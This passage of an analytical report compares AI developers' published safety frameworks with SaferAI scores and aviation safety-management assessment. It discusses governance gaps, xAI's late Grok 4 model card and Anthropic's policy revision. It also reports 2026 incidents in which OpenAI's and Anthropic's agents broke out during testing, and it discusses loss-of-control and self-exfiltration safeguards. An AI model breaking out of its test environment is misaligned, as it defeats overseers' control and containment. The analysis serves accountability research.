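The largest gaps are in checks by people outside the management chain. Developers have adopted more practices that help managers make decisions than practices that let someone else stop those managers. This could reflect a reluctance to give up control, but the scores alone can't establish a motive.

Part of the gap is also a product of arithmetic. A company either has a board risk committee or it doesn't, so scores on such criteria tend to be very low or very high. Suppose that each of twelve developers had a random fifth of all governance practices. The chance that at least one of them had any given practice would be:

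1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

The typical developer would then have 20% of the practices, and the ceiling would be about 93%, even if no company had ever considered and rejected one.

A company may also have chosen a different structure to do the same job. OpenAI relies on an advisory group and has no executive risk officer, while Anthropic has the officer but no standing advisory committee. SaferAI scores the two separately, so each company gets a high mark for the structure it has and a low mark for the one it lacks. ICAO's guidance is more flexible, using "safety manager" to mean a function, not necessarily one individual. At a start-up such as Magic, one respected person with the power to stop a release might be more effective than three committees with overlapping members.

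#### Are the practices missing or unpublished?

Microsoft scores 24% for governance and Amazon 22%, well below Anthropic and G42, even though both are large, established companies. Familiarity with governance practices therefore doesn't fully explain the scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need its own forms of governance, that these companies may not have carried their existing practices over into their frameworks, or that they may face different pressures over how much detail to publish.

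The second explanation has the most support. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA are listed companies, which US law requires to have a board audit committee. Yet all three score 0% for a board committee that oversees risk decisions. They have directors who know how to question management about risk, but they don't say in their frameworks that those directors will examine decisions about dangerous AI models. These companies may only need to widen the duties of an existing committee or, if it already looks at AI, to say so in their frameworks.

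Google DeepMind described its oversight councils in the previous version of its framework, and the company's score for advice and challenge fell when their names were removed. The councils may have carried on as before, but the deletion still matters to a regulator who needs to know whom to contact.

#### Which practices can developers simply copy?

The view that the gaps are a matter of adoption is most convincing for the simplest commitments. A developer can protect staff who report problems, run an emergency drill or give its internal auditors access to the safety team without new research. The companies that do these things include a cloud provider, a chipmaker and an AI laboratory, so the practices don't seem limited to one type of business.

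The comparison is less convincing for oversight outside the board, which accounts for a tenth of the governance score. Anthropic's high score there comes from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while ten developers score 0%. Banks and airlines do not usually have a trust of this kind, so its absence at other AI companies is weak evidence that they are ignoring established practice.

Audit also faces a technical problem. Checking whether staff completed a required test is ordinary audit work, but judging whether the test would detect a dangerous capability depends on the same unsettled science that makes risk analysis difficult for developers. An experienced auditor hired from a bank could help with the routine checks but would be little help in judging the test.

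Ziosi and colleagues also note that little guidance exists on how to divide responsibility within companies that are structured differently. Frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and a developer often builds its own products on the model as well. Where frontier AI is one product among hundreds, the group's chief risk officer may be too remote to question a model launch, while a risk officer inside the AI division may report to the person who wants to launch it.

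The EU's Code of Practice will test whether developers have mostly just failed to adopt or publish known practices, because its signatories have to set out in their frameworks who is responsible for what in managing risk. If that explanation is right, the gap should narrow quickly among the signatories. If they name the required roles but still can't say what an auditor would examine or when a board would intervene, they lack knowledge as well as willingness.

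## Whether a framework's score says anything about safety

A safety framework can fall short in three ways. The developer may have left out an important practice, such as retesting its safeguards after release. It may have included the practice but designed it badly, for example by retesting only against jailbreaks that attackers no longer use. Or it may have written a good plan that its staff don't carry out.

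A reader can easily notice that a framework lacks a practice and can sometimes recognise a badly designed one, but can't tell from the text whether staff follow the plan. SaferAI's scores therefore mostly measure what developers have written down. Aviation inspectors face the same problem when they judge a safety management system (SMS), and they have a scale that separates whether a practice exists, whether it is well designed and whether staff follow it.

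### Aviation's four levels

The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) brings together aviation authorities, including the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Inspectors who use SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) rate each part of an SMS as present, suitable, operating or effective. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) uses the same levels, and an EASA form applies them to an organisation's safety policy.

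| Level | Meaning | Main evidence | EASA's example: the safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The organisation has documented the practice | Manuals and other documents | The accountable manager has signed a policy that covers legal requirements, best practice and continuous improvement |
| Suitable | The practice fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks | Documents, read with knowledge of what the organisation does | The policy is easy to read and specific to the organisation |
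| Operating | Staff use the practice and it produces an output | Records and interviews | The organisation reviews the policy periodically |
| Effective | The practice achieves its purpose and improves safety | Results, such as the organisation's safety performance | The accountable manager understands the policy and is fully engaged in carrying it out |

An authority should approve a new safety management system only when every process is present and suitable, and inspectors can check much of this by reading documents. They then give the organisation time to use the system before checking whether it is operating. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) advises them to issue a formal finding if an established process is not operating. If the process operates but isn't effective, they may only suggest improvements.

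An inspector could apply the same steps to an AI developer's filter against requests for help with biological weapons. The filter is present if the developer has documented it, and suitable if it covers the languages and methods attackers are likely to try. Logs of blocked requests and interviews with the staff who handle alerts could establish that it is operating. Before calling it effective, the inspector would want skilled testers to have tried and failed to get dangerous help past it.

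Inspectors don't count a practice as present unless the organisation has documented it. This rule is fair for someone who can ask to see the internal manuals, but not for a researcher who has only the published framework.

Even a complete set of documents proves little about results. The 2023 update of EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* comes with a warning that "being compliant" does not necessarily mean "being safe" and that authorities shouldn't use the tool as a checklist.

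### How much a document reveals about design

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A developer can score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can also score well for promising outside audits even if the auditors it then hires lack expertise or independence.

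Some criteria cover a framework's design. For instance, developers earn marks for explaining why their thresholds would keep risk within their tolerance. But a scorer is much more likely to notice that this explanation is missing than that a threshold is in the wrong place.

Anthropic's experience shows that some design problems can emerge only in use. The capability thresholds in its May 2025 policy scored 50% for their definitions in words, the joint highest score. The following February, Anthropic (2026) reported that such thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies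 take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A numerical threshold can also be poorly designed. A commenter on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 blog post, objected that a model's tendency to lie under pressure is almost unrelated to the risk of misalignment. If that is right, a developer could set a strict numerical limit on such lying and still have little protection against losing control of its model.

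### Unpublished practices and unkept promises

A score based on documents will be too low for a developer with strong internal practices and a short framework, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues accept that outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits. They defend low scores for unpublished practices by arguing that their criteria cover things developers ought to make public.

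Their example of poor follow-through is Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish evaluation results. Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4*, gives the release date as 9 July 2025. By then xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which include transparency about risk assessments, and had committed in its draft framework to share evaluation results.

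Eight days later, xAI still hadn't published one, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

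xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The final version of the framework has the same date. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version left those thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it prevented anyone from holding the company to them afterward.

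The case may contain both kinds of error. If Hendrycks is right, xAI was testing for dangerous capabilities, a sound practice that outsiders couldn't see. It also failed to publish the results on time. SaferAI's score reflects neither the testing nor the delay. SaferAI gave xAI's August framework 75% for telling the public about its risks, level with the highest-scoring developers, although xAI had just left the public without a safety report for six weeks.

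Another of xAI's scores, 5% for treating risks, fits the outside evidence better. It is the lowest of the twelve companies' scores in that category. Microsoft tested Grok 4 and found it less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered through the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. xAI's safeguards were therefore weak both as described in its framework and in Microsoft's tests. However, Microsoft tested for harmful content in general, while SaferAI's criteria cover catastrophic risks.

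xAI has since published safety results for at least one later model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and follows a newer framework dated 31 December 2025. In that framework, xAI (2025) refers to ISO/IEC 42001, though citing a standard isn't the same as holding a certificate for it. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grading sheets still used the August 2025 text, so xAI's D may not reflect the company's current rules.

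### What a falling score means

Repeated scoring can show which commitments a developer has weakened. It is less clear what the weakening says about safety, as three revisions illustrate.

| Revision | Main changes | Effect on SaferAI's scores | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commitments on outside testing and incident response became optional | Lower on five criteria. Total fell from 18% to 16% | No clear ones |
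| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | Thresholds, monitoring and governance became less specific | Lower on four criteria. Total stayed at 20% | No clear ones |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | The company dropped its unilateral pause commitment | The published study doesn't cover version 3.0 | Detailed public explanation |

(The earlier totals for xAI and Google DeepMind come from SaferAI's July 2025 edition.)

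xAI mostly changed verbs, replacing "would" with "may" in many places. In the introduction to the August text, xAI (2025) describes even its thresholds and metrics as ones that it "may utilize".

Google DeepMind's total stayed the same, even though it lost marks on four criteria. One likely reason is that version 3.0 of its framework also added material, including new areas of risk. The total doesn't show that the company can now justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

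An outsider cannot tell in either case whether practice changed. Google DeepMind may monitor its models just as before but publish less about it. Stelling and colleagues add that this uncertainty may matter more when a revision comes close to an important release.

#### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its policy besides the ambiguous thresholds: governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned towards competitiveness, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

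The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against theft by state-level attackers into the recommendations. It also no longer commits to producing an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would probably score lower than its predecessor on commitments to halt, where Anthropic had scored 50%, and on safeguards for the company's most dangerous future models. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, as GovAI points out, so its models were as well protected immediately after the change as before.

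Some of the lost marks would also have been for a promise weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this exception to cover any case where a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The researchers at GovAI already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

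Candour explains only part of the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. GovAI thinks that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

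A lower score for version 3.0 would therefore reflect both more candour and a real reduction in promised future protection. For xAI and Google DeepMind, the evidence supports only the conclusion that they now promise less in public.

### What the 2026 break-ins can and cannot show

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are the most obvious test of whether scores predict conduct. Several of SaferAI's criteria are somewhat relevant to the break-ins.

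The closest match is *Measures against loss of control*, where OpenAI scores 30% and no other developer scores above 22%. A reader of the 2025 scores could fairly have identified this as a weak point, but every company was weak here, so the scores wouldn't have helped anyone guess which company would have an incident.

*Security*, on which OpenAI and Anthropic each score 40%, is less relevant than its name suggests because the break-ins began inside the companies. SaferAI's definition includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, but Anthropic earned much of its credit for measures covering supply chains, offices and staff.

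A higher score on the *thorough testing* criterion may even indicate less safety. OpenAI has the top score for trying to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities, at 90%, and Anthropic has 75%. The incidents happened during tests. A developer that pushes an agent hard to show what it can do also needs a well-sealed test environment, but this criterion gives no credit for one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have the two highest totals. If incidents struck two of the twelve developers at random, the chance that they would be the top two is:

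1 ÷ 66 ≈ 1.5%

Both companies build some of the most capable agents and test them intensively, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. They also discovered and disclosed what happened. A company that ran few tests, or didn't check its logs, would have nothing to report. These differences explain the pattern much better than the idea that a good framework makes break-ins more likely. In addition, Anthropic's score is for its old policy.

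More incidents wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because there are so few developers. With twelve companies, the correlation between scores and safety records would have to reach about 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strong, to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even then, differences in the companies' models and in how openly they report could explain it.

A more promising approach is to check whether developers keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues suggest comparing commitments with practice through model reports, case studies and interviews. Researchers could start with commitments that have a clear deadline or trigger and record whether the developer met them. xAI's late model card would count as a failure. By contrast, Anthropic says it activated its third level of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, as its policy required. With enough of these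 records, researchers could test whether developers with higher scores keep more of their commitments.

### Learning, accountability and writing for the rubric

How much a low score matters depends partly on what the framework is for. A developer that uses its framework to learn how to manage risks needs room to revise it, but outsiders can only hold the developer to account if its commitments are specific enough to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit learning better than accountability.

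These purposes don't always conflict. By Anthropic's account, a strict commitment helped it learn, because the firm requirements in its old policy forced it to develop better filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that strictness also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Stricter consequences give staff more reason to interpret an ambiguous test result as falling below the threshold. An independent tester with no stake in the launch could reduce that pressure without weakening the commitment.

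Version 3.0 adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to serve both purposes. Anthropic calls the goals non-binding but promises to grade its progress openly. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. Such goals are useful for learning, and outsiders can at least see whether the company meets them, though they would have to rely on its own grades. Under SaferAI's rules, an optional goal would score lower than a firm promise.

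Developers can also write their frameworks to fit a published rubric. SaferAI scores only the text, so a typical developer could raise its score by copying its competitors' best passages without running any more tests.

SM ICG recommends against scoring an SMS, partly because scores can encourage the wrong behaviour and undermine a good safety culture. If an authority still wants scores, the group suggests giving effective practices much more weight and not using the result as a pass mark. SaferAI can't apply that weighting using published documents alone, because they contain too little evidence of which practices are effective.

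The large developers show little sign so far of writing their frameworks to score well. Most scores are very low, and xAI and Google DeepMind lost marks they could have kept by leaving their old wording unchanged. Developers would be more tempted to write for the score if regulators or big customers began to rely on it. A promise made only to raise a score can still be useful, because outsiders can ask whether the company has kept it, and in California breaking it may lead to a penalty.

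### Evidence from inside the companies

Someone independent has to see records and talk to staff to learn whether a practice is being carried out or is effective. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check.

The yearly review checks whether the company has followed its own procedures. In aviation's terms, it can show that parts of the system are operating, but not that they are effective.

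External review of Anthropic's risk reports goes further, because it could provide evidence on whether the safeguards are suitable and perhaps on whether they are effective. The reports explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. Anthropic says outside experts without major conflicts of interest would see a full or nearly full version and publish a review of the company's reasoning.

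According to GovAI, external review is compulsory only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model can do something like automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, it said that none of its models yet required external review, though it was already running pilots. The company argues that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader reviews. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them, and that until then it is largely "grading its own homework". Anthropic updated the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

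Governments can also request evidence that researchers can't see. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, and its questions concern how the companies' safety frameworks work in practice and with what results, rather than how they are worded. California's new framework for independent AI audits could eventually provide similar evidence about more companies.

How often outsiders review a developer will matter as much as what they are allowed to see. SM ICG advises inspectors to reassess whether a practice is suitable when an organisation changes significantly. AI developers replace their models within months, so a company could retire a model, and perhaps its safeguards, before an annual review.
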